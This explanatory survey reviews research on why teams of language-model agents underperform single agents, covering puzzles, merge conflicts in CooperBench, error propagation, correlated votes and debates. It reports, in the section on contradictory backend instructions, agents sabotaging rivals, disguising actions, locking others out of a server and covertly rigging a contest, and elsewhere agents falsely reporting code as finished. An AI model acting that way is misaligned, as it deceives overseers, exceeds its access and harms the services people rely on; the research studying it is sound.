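*The Collaboration Tax* extends this design from one kind of maze to 32 puzzles. Sun and colleagues tested 11 models from seven providers, including 17,600 runs by pairs of identical models. The tax, or coordination gap, is the solo score minus the pair's score. On average, pairs lost 44.3% of the solo score on spatial puzzles, 23.6% on relational puzzles and 15.3% on constraint puzzles, or 28.1% overall. Every model lost the most on spatial puzzles and the least on constraint puzzles. One wrong step in a maze invalidates the rest of the route, whereas a mistake about one family relationship may affect only one answer.

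The weakest models lost about half their solo score when paired. GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone and 0.932 in a pair, a loss of about 6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.945 and 0.869, a loss of about 8%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the loss shrinks steadily as models get more capable. However, the chart they cite sorts models by average loss, not by a separate measure of ability, so it does not test that claim. In the maze study, the larger Grok 3 did worse in pairs than Grok 3 mini, which is evidence against a strict ordering by capability.

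On constraint puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone. This can happen because models don't always make full use of what is in their context. An ideal agent with all the information would do at least as well as a team whose members each had part of it.

The solo agents were also prompted to review their solution after answering, which was meant to match the repeated passes that a conversation allows. The review made almost no difference for GPT-5, but it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.899 to 0.945. Without it, Sonnet's lower solo score would shrink the gap between working alone and in a pair from 0.076 to 0.030, although Sun and colleagues write that removing the review would, if anything, widen the tax. For the strongest models, much of the measured tax may therefore depend on how thoroughly the solo agent checks its work.

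Sun and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1-nano, a weak model, with three stronger ones. Two instances of GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.352. GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5 scored 0.756 when GPT-4.1-nano wrote first and 0.706 when GPT-5 did. Pairs with the other two stronger models scored about the same in either order, so the advantage of having the stronger model go first, seen in the maze study, did not appear in this wider set of puzzles.

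### Where the conversations broke down

To find out what went wrong, the researchers had a model describe 700 failed runs in its own words. They sorted the descriptions into 16 themes and grouped the themes under four stages of a conversation. The examples in the table come from different puzzles.

| Stage | What a successful pair does | What happened in a failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Bases every claim on information that one of the agents has | Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped rows and columns and reported walls that did not exist |
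| Querying | Asks the partner for a specific missing fact | Two instances of GPT-4o-mini took turns announcing clues, asked for none, and got 1 of 12 entries right |
| Integration | Writes down the facts from both halves together before deciding | Two instances of DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended a maze after planning a single move |
| Re-derivation | Has the receiving agent recompute the answer before accepting it | An instance of DeepSeek-V4-Pro sent a route through a square that its own map showed as a wall, and ended the run in the same message |

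The maze run that ended after a single move consisted of four messages. The first agent looked at its half of the map, proposed a step to the right and asked what its partner could see. The partner repeated the step but didn't describe its half. The first agent agreed and asked what the partner saw after moving. The partner replied only with the phrase that ends the conversation. Their route was two squares long and scored 0.083. The agents never wrote out a combined map, so they had no complete route to check.

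An automated judge found at least two of the four stages missing in 67% of the failed runs, and none missing in 12.8%. Its labels for the first three stages agreed well with the majority of four human experts (kappa between 0.67 and 0.73), but less well for re-derivation (0.51). A missing integration step was the best single predictor of a large tax. This correlation may not be causal, because a pair that is close to a solution may find it easier to write out a combined map.

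The prompt repair is a better test of cause and effect. Sun and colleagues added four instructions to the prompts, one for each stage. Agents had to cite the source of every quantitative claim, ask a specific question in their second message, and write out the combined facts before proposing an answer. Before the conversation could end, the other agent had to show its own recalculation. The table shows what percentage of the original gap the repair closed, first with all four instructions and then with one removed.

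| Instructions | Spatial | Relational | Constraints | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 27.1 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 38.3 |
| Without grounding | 37.3 | −2.4 | 45.6 | 27.7 |
| Without querying | 12.1 | 18.4 | 28.2 | 18.4 |
| Without integration | 30.3 | 27.5 | 55.2 | 36.3 |
| Without re-derivation | 2.3 | 2.8 | 29.4 | 9.9 |

The full repair closed 38.3% of the gap, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 52%. The intervals for single types of puzzle are much wider, such as about 3% to 79% for relational puzzles. Sun and colleagues conclude that each type has its own weakest stage, but the overall results fit a simpler explanation, that the instruction to recalculate produced most of the improvement. Without that instruction, the repair closed only a tenth of the gap. Removing the integration instruction made hardly any difference, even though missing integration had been the best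 predictor of a large tax.

With the repair, the agents took fewer turns per run (15.9, down from 18.2) but wrote longer messages, for about 43% more text. In Sun and colleagues' paired runs, the average score rose from 0.402 to 0.439. The starting score is well below the average of about 0.62 for pairs of all eleven models, which suggests that the repair was tested mainly on weaker models. Stronger models lose less to begin with, so they may gain less from the repair.

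### Poor messages and limited length

The losses in these puzzles came mostly from poor messages rather than from limits on communication. A seven-by-seven map has only 49 symbols, which fit easily into one message, and Sun and colleagues set no limit on message length. They did limit conversations to 50 exchanges, but only 4% of completed runs reached that limit, and excluding those runs lowers the average loss only from 28.1% to 27.4%. The weakened approvals in the office tasks and the missing interface details in AppSci-Bench also came from poor messages. A few more words would have preserved the approval requirement, and the orchestrator could have copied the interface into its brief.

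Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested the effect of keeping messages short. Agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one game, an agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and must work out that the lamps show how to set the dials. Eight agents each played one round, called a life, and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. For comparison, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history.

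Notes of 300 characters were long enough in principle, since one of the weaker models reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with a note of that length written by the game's designer, compared with 0.6% without a note. Yet after eight lives, the chain of agents passing notes had learned only about as much as the single agent had after four. Across six models, between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its full history was lost in the notes.

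Liu then varied what the agents could read. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives, it did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not in itself reduce performance. In another variant, the next agent still received only 300 characters, but the writer of the note could reread all earlier lives. On the games with the largest losses, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes then contained 47% of a game's rules, up from 24%. Most of the loss therefore came from basing each note on the previous one. A writer who has seen only one life and a short note can't discover a rule that becomes apparent only over several lives.

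In Liu's games, telling writers to record evidence, revise the old note or keep a ledger of confirmed and rejected ideas made little difference, but in the puzzles, better instructions closed more than a third of the gap. This is probably because the agents in the puzzles already had the facts and only needed to exchange and check them, while the writers in Liu's games hadn't yet worked out the rules. Longer notes did help because they had room for raw observations that a later agent could interpret.

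Length limits do the most harm when the writer can't yet tell what will matter. Suppose five workers each read 100,000 tokens, so that their full traces total 500,000. A lead agent with the 200,000-token limit of Anthropic's system could read at most 40% of that, so the workers have to leave something out before anyone knows what the final answer will require. A larger context window would let the lead agent read more, but context rot could make it use what it reads less well.

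In the carmaker example, the worker wrote a poor message, because it could have reported in one sentence which factory held the certificate. But if the user later asks which factory uses less water, even a careful summary of certificates and delivery times won't contain the answer. The lead agent would have to return to the worker's sources, or to a stored record of them.

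## How parallel workers produce results that do not fit together

Workers that write code or edit a shared document change things that other workers depend on. Each starts with a copy of the same files, and that copy goes out of date as soon as another worker changes its own. The mismatch usually stays hidden until someone combines the copies. A worker that only reads and reports can leave out a fact, but it doesn't create this kind of mismatch.

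Agents' instructions leave out many of the choices that later conflict. An agent that adds a feature has to decide what to name a function, which unit to use for a price and what to return when a value is missing. Two agents make these choices separately, and often neither treats them as important enough to mention to the other.

### Textual and semantic conflicts

Git, the most widely used program for tracking and merging versions of code, compares each agent's changed copy with the version both started from. If only one agent changed a line, Git keeps that change. If both changed the same line in different ways, Git reports a textual conflict for someone else to resolve.

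Suppose a shop's software contains two functions, one that looks up a price and one that prints a receipt:

```python
def load_price(item):
    return item["cents"]

def print_receipt(item):
    print(item["name"], load_price(item))
```

One agent has to make `load_price` return euros. Another has to add a delivery fee of 250 cents to the receipt, which shows its total in cents. The first agent edits only the second line, and the other agent edits only the last. Git therefore merges their work without complaint:

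```python
def load_price(item):
    return item["cents"] / 100

def print_receipt(item):
    print(item["name"], load_price(item) + 250)
```

For an item that costs 1,000 cents, the delivery agent's own copy printed 1,250, as intended, but the merged program added 250 to 10 and printed 260. This is a semantic conflict, in which the changes merge cleanly but rest on incompatible assumptions. The features themselves were compatible, because the delivery agent could have read the stored cents directly.

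If the delivery agent had added the fee inside `load_price`, both agents would have edited the same line, and Git would have stopped the merge and reported a textual conflict, which takes time to resolve. Git does not detect semantic conflicts, so they are found only if someone tests or reads the combined program.

Khatua and colleagues describe a case from Jinja2, a Python library for filling in templates. Its `groupby` filter sorts items into groups, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same value, and the other had to add one that reverses the order of the groups. Both options belonged in the same line of code, so the agents exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, about who would edit which lines.

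The agent responsible for the reverse order added both options itself to avoid a textual conflict. It reported that the upper and lower case option was on by default, although the specification required it to be off. The other agent had mentioned the correct default, but neither checked that they agreed. Khatua and colleagues conclude that one sentence about the default would have prevented the failure.

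### The CooperBench experiment

CooperBench, first published in January 2026, contains 652 tasks of this kind from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Eight of its creators, all with software engineering experience, wrote 199 small features, which change an average of 52 lines of code each. They grouped the features into 34 pools, and each task pairs two features from the same pool. In 77.3% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict when merged.

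As in the image example, each agent was assigned one feature and had its own copy of the code. It could not see its partner's assignment or files. The agents could message each other at any time, and the recipient saw each message in its context at its next step. Each agent could take up to 100 actions.

The scoring software then tried to merge the two sets of changes. If the plain merge didn't produce a working program, the software kept both agents' versions of the disputed lines. If that also failed, a small language model trained for the purpose cleaned up trivial conflicts, such as differences in indentation. A pair succeeded only if the merged program passed the tests for both features.

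Khatua and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeed 25% of the time in pairs, about half the solo rate. The table gives more exact rates, calculated from their counts of solved tasks.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Share of solo score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
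| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

In the split puzzles, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost less than a tenth of their solo scores. Those pairs had to agree on one answer that both could read in the conversation. The programming agents, by contrast, each changed files that the other couldn't see.

The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty, where Khatua and colleagues suspect that agents struggle to program and coordinate at once. It was small on very easy tasks, and also on very hard tasks and for the weakest model, where solo scores were already low.

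A pair could still score low because one agent failed at its own feature. In the version of the study for an October 2026 conference, Khatua and colleagues therefore also looked at pairs in which each agent could implement its feature alone. The best models still failed on about half of these. Dividing the work doesn't make failure inevitable, since pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same constraints, compared with 3 out of 10 for agents.

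In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each added agent brings another feature, because more features must then work at once. If each feature had an independent 83% chance of working, two would work together in about 69% of tasks, three in 57% and four in 47%. The measured rates fell faster than that, which suggests that the added agents also interfered with each other's work. But the tasks came from only three sets and were unusually easy for pairs, and Khatua and colleagues report no scores for a single agent working on three or four features.

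The decline can be much smaller in other kinds of work. *CoCoBench* (2026) tests how well models plan the actions of several agents in a simulated physical environment, where the objects and possible actions are listed explicitly. Average success fell only from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable. Dividing information among planners still lowered success. A central planner that saw every agent's observations succeeded in 48.0% of cases, compared with 39.6% for separate planners that exchanged messages and 36.7% for separate planners that did not.

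### Why messages prevented conflicts but not failures

Khatua and colleagues repeated the programming experiment without the message channel. For most models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, messaging significantly reduced textual conflicts. Messaging did not significantly raise any model's final success rate, even though agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication.

The scores at each stage of merging explain part of this. With GPT-5, 20.4% of tasks passed after a plain merge when the agents could talk, but only 13.9% when they couldn't. Both rates were 27.9% after software kept both versions of the disputed lines and cleaned up trivial conflicts. Software could therefore have resolved many of the conflicts that the messages prevented.

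Preventing the remaining failures required agreement on what the code should do, but the agents' messages were mostly about where to edit it. Agents that included a plan in their first message had textual conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for those that did not. In runs without conflicts, agents also mentioned more line numbers (an average of 32.6, compared with 22.5 in runs with conflicts) and sent about two plans for every question, compared with 1.3. Khatua and colleagues interpret the questions as a symptom of trouble.

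These are correlations, so early plans may prevent conflicts, or agents may find it easier to plan early when their features overlap less. Difficulty alone is an unlikely explanation, because the difference persisted in seven of eight groups of tasks sorted by difficulty. The difference also concerns conflicts, not success, and the Jinja2 agents failed even though they planned their edits in detail.

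The prompt probably encouraged this focus on location. In it, Khatua and colleagues told agents that they must prevent merge conflicts and asked for exact file paths and line ranges, but did not ask them to agree on default values, units or what a function returns. The researchers had added the instructions about lines because earlier agents sent vague messages and edited the same places. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can divide a file between them when told to, but weaker evidence of what agents would discuss if the prompt covered design.

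In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), Hao Zhu, one of the study's lead researchers, says the agents' fluent English often hid failures, though he had expected it to help them coordinate. In one run, an agent warned its partner that adding a certain section of code to both copies would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the other agent's part. The merged file kept the partner's version, which omitted the curly braces the tests required.

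### Causes in 50 failed runs

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation: an agent knows its partner's plan but acts as if the partner's work will not exist | 42% | An agent learned where its partner would add a list of filters, then wrote code that did not allow for the list |
| Commitment: an agent doesn't do what it promised | 32% | An agent promised a check at certain lines and reported it finished, but the merged code did not contain it |
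| Communication: the agents fail to share information or reach a decision | 26% | An agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer |

In the largest group, the partner had already explained its plan clearly, so a more complete message would not have been enough. The losses in the previous section arose because the next agent often never received the decisive fact. An agent that edits code in parallel also has to work out what the program will look like once its own changes are combined with changes it can't see, and write code for that program instead of the current version.

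Agents often ignore accurate messages from their partners. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training contributes to this, because models learn to rely on evidence they can observe and to distrust claims they can't check. Agents in separate workspaces can't check what a partner says about its code. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The broken promises are harder to classify. In one run, an agent reported that it had added two parameters to a function, but the merged code contained only one. A model working alone can also claim to have finished something it hasn't, but it can discover the mistake when the next part of its program fails. Here, the partner built on a claim it could not check. The false report may therefore be an individual error that dividing the work made more harmful.

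The percentages correspond to 21, 16 and 13 runs, so they give only a rough ranking. The cause labels are also less certain than the study's labels for visible symptoms, such as duplicated work or unanswered questions. A model labeled the symptoms, and human experts agreed with it in 48 of 50 cases. The researchers labeled the causes themselves and report no comparable check.

### How much depends on the separate workspaces

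CooperBench makes coordination harder than it is in much ordinary programming. A manager who knew that two features changed the same function would often give both to one person or schedule one after the other. Developers who work in parallel usually share a code repository, where they can fetch each other's changes, and they can test the combined program before delivering it. The original experiment allowed none of this, and no agent was responsible for the merged result.

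The project has since tested less restrictive arrangements with GPT-5.5. CooperBench's *team harness ablation report* compares them on the same 50 tasks, and CooperBench (2026) gives results for the full set. In the arrangement with a leader, one of the two agents combined both features before submitting them.

| GPT-5.5 | 50 tasks | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 48% | 56% |
| Two peers, messages only | 26% | not reported |
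| Two peers, shared repository | 56% | 51% |
| A leader and a second agent | 62% | 61% |

With messages only, GPT-5.5 lost 46% of its solo score, about as much as GPT-5 had in the original study. On the full set, peers with a shared repository lost about 9%. This is fairly good evidence that separate workspaces caused much of the original gap and that a newer model didn't remove it. The comparison between the two studies is inexact because the later one used stricter scoring, which kept only the first agent's version when changes conflicted instead of trying to keep both.

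Small samples also make these rankings unstable. In another run on 50 tasks, the solo agent solved 27 and the peers with a shared repository solved 25, reversing the order in the table. CooperBench (2026) reports that with a different harness, the solo agent solved 28 of 50 tasks, the peers 20 of 48 and the team with a leader 29 of 50. The team with a leader beat the solo agent more clearly on the full set, by 5 to 6 percentage points. Its median time was 4 minutes 23 seconds, against 3 minutes 50 seconds for the solo agent, because the leader spent about two minutes combining the work after the other agent had finished.

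A shared repository also created a new way to fail. In 32% of the full-set runs with peers, both agents submitted identical code. The project's report attributes this to agents copying each other's work until only one feature remained, but that can't explain most of these cases. Only 13% of the pairs merged cleanly, yet 51% passed, so many of the identical submissions, or of the first agents' versions, must have contained both features.

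In 72% of failures among peers with a shared repository, no tests had run, usually because the changes could not be applied or the program crashed on loading. The project concludes that the bottleneck was integration rather than programming.

Agents that work one after the other avoid some of these problems. On 14 especially interdependent tasks, CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) reports 8 successes when one agent handed its work and a written agreement about the code to the next. A solo agent solved 5, and two agents working in parallel solved 2, or 3 with a written agreement and a guarded merge. The project tried many designs on few tasks, so the best result may be partly due to chance, but both parallel designs did worse than the solo agent.

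### An audit of the tasks

In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined CooperBench while testing their own system for teams of agents. They judged 183 of the 652 tasks faulty because the hidden tests required something the descriptions didn't specify. In one case, the description named a parameter `compress`, but the test used `compression`. In another, the description specified two file formats and the test required a third.

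A few pairs of features also contradicted each other. In one pair, one description required a program to preserve a file's read-only status when saving it elsewhere, and the other required the new file to be writable by default. Khatua and colleagues had written joint solutions that passed all the tests, but passing the tests doesn't prove that the descriptions are compatible.

The faults lower scores but don't explain why pairs do worse. On the 469 tasks left after the audit, GPT-5.5 solved 66.3% alone, 59.1% as peers with a shared repository and 74.4% as a team with a leader. The ranking was the same before the audit, but the gap between one agent and two peers grew from about 5 points to 7. On 47 tasks that the audit accepted, one Claude Opus 4.6 agent solved 26 and two ordinary peers solved 13. Working as peers therefore halved the score, the same size of loss as in the original study,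 even though Opus 4.6 is a stronger model from 2026.

Du and colleagues report that two agents using their system, which turns lessons from earlier conflicts into enforced rules, solved 28 of those 47 tasks. That is only two more than the solo agent solved, which is too small a difference to establish an advantage. Their best score on the larger set, 79.1%, also depends on which tasks they removed in the audit. Their system had passed only 21 of the removed tasks, while each of the three GPT-5.5 arrangements had passed more than 50. If those tasks were included, their system would have solved about 60% of all 652, slightly less than the GPT-5.5 team with a leader.

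### Fewer conflicts through less shared work

Agents can also avoid conflicts by staying out of each other's files. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of 10 to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository. To add code, an agent opened a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into the main version.

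Groups of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests when running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 980 when running Claude Opus 4.6, but merged few of them. Many of the requests conflicted with each other, and the agents then abandoned them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but the typical agent wrote nearly all of the code in its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 merged a high share of its requests and also did substantial work on shared files.

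A high merge rate can therefore mean that agents coordinate well or that they hardly work together. It also doesn't measure the quality of the combined program. All the games were poor, with confusing interfaces and a pace too fast for human players. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

The agents' similarity caused further overlap. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time created a branch, a separate line of work in the repository, with the same name. Unlike people who don't talk to each other, instances of one model with similar contexts often make the same choice, so they can duplicate work or collide even when many alternatives are available. This mattered less in Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities because the agents didn't build on each other's results.

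### Contradictory instructions for one backend

Every pair in CooperBench was supposed to have a joint solution. Anthropic ran an experiment in which none existed. Three instances of the same model were each told to rewrite the same Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At the start, none of them knew about the others. They worked for four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

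Each agent soon found that something kept undoing its work. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage the competing versions and protect their own, and some disguised what they were doing or locked the other agents out of the server.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the run never settled. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

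The later models were not consistently less forceful before reaching a final outcome. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent took control by force before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. Counting only final outcomes therefore misses some of the harm, since a real service might have been unavailable in the meantime. Anthropic concludes that greater skill doesn't by itself make models more cooperative, and that a more capable agent can take forceful action faster.

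In successful truces, agents often removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a human to decide. In several runs with Mythos 5, they instead held a contest to see which version performed best. The Rust agent privately looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up their assignments. The contest ended the fight, but the agents had settled a question that the people who gave the instructions should have decided.

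The cause here differs from that of the failures in CooperBench. The two Jinja2 agents had compatible goals, and one accurate sentence could have saved their work. The backend agents had three instructions that could not all be satisfied, however well they described their goals to each other. Communication let them discover the contradiction and stop working against each other, but only someone with the authority to change an instruction could resolve it.

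The failure to deliver all three versions is therefore a fault in the task, but the sabotage is more plausibly a coordination failure. A single agent given all three instructions would have had no rival to sabotage and could have asked which language to use. Anthropic did not report such a control, so it is unknown how often a single agent would have asked.

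## How errors spread and why checks miss them

A mistake by one agent does more damage when other agents build on it. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each of which needs the result of the step before, and agents get each step right with probability *p*. The task succeeds only if every step does:

P(success) = pⁿ

At 99% per step, 10 steps succeed 90% of the time, but 100 steps succeed only 37% of the time. Now put a verifier after each step that catches and repairs a share *d* of the errors. The error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − d), which gives

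P(success) = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)]ⁿ

| Verifier after each of 100 steps | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Catches half of the errors | 61% |
| Catches 90% | 90% |
| Catches 90%, but spoils 1 in 200 correct steps | 55% |

The second and third rows assume that the verifier raises no false alarms. The last row includes false alarms that damage correct work. Although these are rare, they remove most of the verifier's benefit, because a chain contains far more correct steps than faulty ones.

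The formula also treats every remaining error as fatal and errors at different steps as independent. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of agents that work out sales tax, uses the same product as a baseline and warns that real results can be better or worse. They are better when errors cluster in the same hard cases. For example, if one task in ten has an error rate of 10% per step and the rest have none, the average is still 1%, but about 90% of 100-step tasks succeed instead of the 37% the formula predicts. Results are worse when handing over the work adds new errors.

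Some errors also spread further than others. *OrchestraBench* (2026) measured this in 750 runs of pipelines built from Claude models. For semantic errors, where a result looks plausible but is wrong, the average spread rose from 0.93 in pipelines three steps deep to 4.67 in pipelines seven steps deep, partly because a longer pipeline has more later steps for an error to reach. Tool faults did not spread, probably because a failed tool call is easier to notice than a plausible wrong number.

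### What verifiers miss

Many verifiers check something easier than what the user asked for. In ChatDev, reviewers passed a faulty chess program after checking that the code compiled. Verification failures make up about a quarter of the MAST labels. The quality of a check depends partly on the task. *DIANOIA* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of task: those with a complete check, such as short programming problems that come with tests; mathematics problems, where checks give limited information; and open-ended tasks, many of which have no external check. Even complete tests for each part can miss a fault in the whole, as in the shop example.

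Verifiers that read only a summary miss errors made while writing it. In the carmaker example, a verifier with only the worker's summary would have approved the recommendation too, because the mistake was visible only on the supplier's website.

This is compatible with Cognition's experience that reviewers find more problems without the programming agent's context, because a reviewer can have the requirements and the original evidence without that agent's whole history.

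Verifiers also share blind spots with the agents they check and with each other. In the 100-step chain, a second verifier that catches 90% of what the first one missed would raise the success rate from 90% to 99%. If it missed exactly the same errors, the rate would stay at 90%.

### How many independent votes a group contains

A majority vote checks answers without a separate verifier. Its value depends on *r*, the correlation between two voters' errors across many questions. If each voter is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions. At *r* = 0.3, both are wrong on 8.8%.

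Correlation makes the average of *n* votes less reliable. If each vote has variance σ², the variance of the average is σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n, whereas *m* independent votes would give σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Ten copies with a correlation of r = 0.3 count as about 2.7 votes. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/r, so copies with this correlation can never count as more than about 3.3 votes, however many there are.

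Measured correlations are often higher. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to classify software. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, drew 32 answers from one model at a time on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In their tests, 32 answers reached 96% to 98% of the ceiling of 1/r, which implies the range of correlations in the table.

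| Voters | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| 32 answers from one model (Yu and colleagues) | roughly 0.4 to 0.6 | about 1.6 to 2.2 |
| 9 different models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 5 different models (*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages*) | 0.52 | 1.6 |

These figures show that models from different companies can still make many of the same mistakes. They can't be used to measure how much independence a developer gains by mixing models, because the tasks differ.

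Copies of one model have correlated errors even if the harness samples each answer separately, because some questions are hard for that model every time. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. A single answer is then right 78% of the time, and the correlation between two copies' errors is about 0.34. If each question has only two possible answers, a vote among very many copies removes the occasional errors in the first group but gets every question in the second group wrong, so its accuracy is only 80%.

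Voting works less well when models make the same mistakes, as they often do. A correct answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered among many options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The 98.4% overstates the models' combined knowledge, because with 15 models and a few options, one may guess correctly. Still, the gap between that figure and the vote's score shows why recognising the right answer can be harder than producing it.

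Kohli's nine models also tended to make the same errors. Their vote scored 72.0%, against 71.8% for the best single model, and on two other datasets the best model beat the vote by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. In a simulation of nine voters with the same individual error patterns but independent errors, the vote scored about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because the reference answers were majority verdicts of 100 people, many on sentences that people disagreed about.

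Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to make more correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Yu and colleagues found that varying the prompts lowered the correlation in 55 of 60 combinations of model and test, by 16% on average. A reduction of that size from r = 0.5 would raise the ceiling only from 2 votes to about 2.4.

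### What happens when agents debate

Agents in a debate can explain their answers, so an agent with good evidence should be able to persuade a mistaken majority. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined how often such an agent fails to do so. They ran 7,300 tasks on eight datasets covering finance, medicine, ethics, programming and general questions. Most teams had three, five or seven agents, based on open models from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B.

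In most non-programming tasks, the agents first answered alone. For up to four more rounds, they saw each other's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could change their own. If they still disagreed, a moderator chose an answer from their final answers and explanations. In some runs, a supervisor also asked questions and gave guidance between rounds.

The teams failed 3,543 tasks, and the debates on 3,211 of them had more than one round. A language model labelled these traces, often giving a single trace several labels. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 200.

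| Category | Failed traces | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery: the group doesn't repair an error or keep a correction | 3,046 | 94.9% |
| Consensus: the group settles on an answer in a faulty way | 2,677 | 83.4% |
| Coordination: roles, moderator or procedure cause or worsen the failure | 1,702 | 53.0% |
| Tools and evidence: agents don't find, share or use evidence correctly | 1,430 | 44.5% |
| Reasoning: an agent misunderstands the task or draws a bad inference | 1,390 | 43.3% |
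| Communication: agents don't exchange or challenge arguments effectively | 456 | 14.2% |

The most common specific labels were keeping a wrong interpretation after a correction (1,993 traces) and agreeing too early (1,913). Pitre and colleagues conclude that failing to correct a mistake often matters more than the mistake itself. They report reasoning errors in 35% of both successful and failed debates, but recovery failures in 37% of successful debates and 94% of failed ones.

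This contrast is weaker than it looks because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to recover. The labelling model was also given the outcome of the failed debates, but not of the 500 successful ones. It nevertheless found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates, so a team can make mistakes and still reach the right answer.

Moderator or hierarchy failure appears in 1,379 traces. This label includes 856 cases of unstable coordination, in which the group drifted or kept changing direction, and 348 in which a moderator or supervisor asked poor questions or did not pursue an unresolved point. Only 219 traces, or 6.8% of all failures, involve a bad final selection or a faulty combination of the agents' answers. Adding a supervisor made answers less likely to swing back and forth but did not significantly reduce the overall failure rate.

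Pitre and colleagues also compared the first-round majority answer with the final answer. Groups went from a correct majority to a wrong final answer in 3.6% of all debates, or about one in eleven of those that started with a correct majority. They corrected a wrong majority in 20.7% of all debates. Overall, debate raised the share of correct answers from 38.7% to 55.8%. Part of this gain comes from a medical test on which only 7% of groups started with a correct majority. On the ethics test, debate lowered the share from 70.5% to 61.5%.

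Agents that started with the right answer usually lost when they were in the minority. In 13.5% of debates, the group overrode at least one agent that had started with the right answer and gave a wrong final answer. In another 5.8%, a minority started with the right answer and the final answer was correct. Such minorities prevailed about 41% of the time with three agents, but only 12% of the time with seven. Teams of different sizes did not all do the same tasks, but in comparisons on the same questions, larger teams also suppressed more correct minority answers and did not fail significantly less often.

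The agents' stated confidence was little help in deciding whom to believe. It rose by about 10 points, to 89, in debates that ended with a wrong answer, and by 6 points, to 93, in debates that ended with a correct one. Access to evidence helped much more. On two sets of questions that required combining several facts, retrieving relevant documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%.

Pitre and colleagues compared teams with each other, not with one agent that had all the evidence, so their counts don't measure a coordination gap. Many of the models are also weaker than current ones. The results are better evidence of how debates go wrong than of how often current systems fail.

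### The Flag Game

Debating agents usually all see the same question, so it is hard to tell whether good evidence or social pressure changed an agent's answer. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), a study from NTT Research and Harvard, controlled what each agent saw. The game hides one of 28 national flags and shows each agent a small piece of it. A piece with red and white stripes might fit both France and Peru, while a blue piece would rule out Peru.

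In the main experiment, each turn paired two GPT-4o agents at random. One named a country and gave a reason in one sentence, and the other added this message to a memory that held the last eight messages. The number of turns grew with the size of the group, but a game ended early if the agents agreed completely five times in a row.

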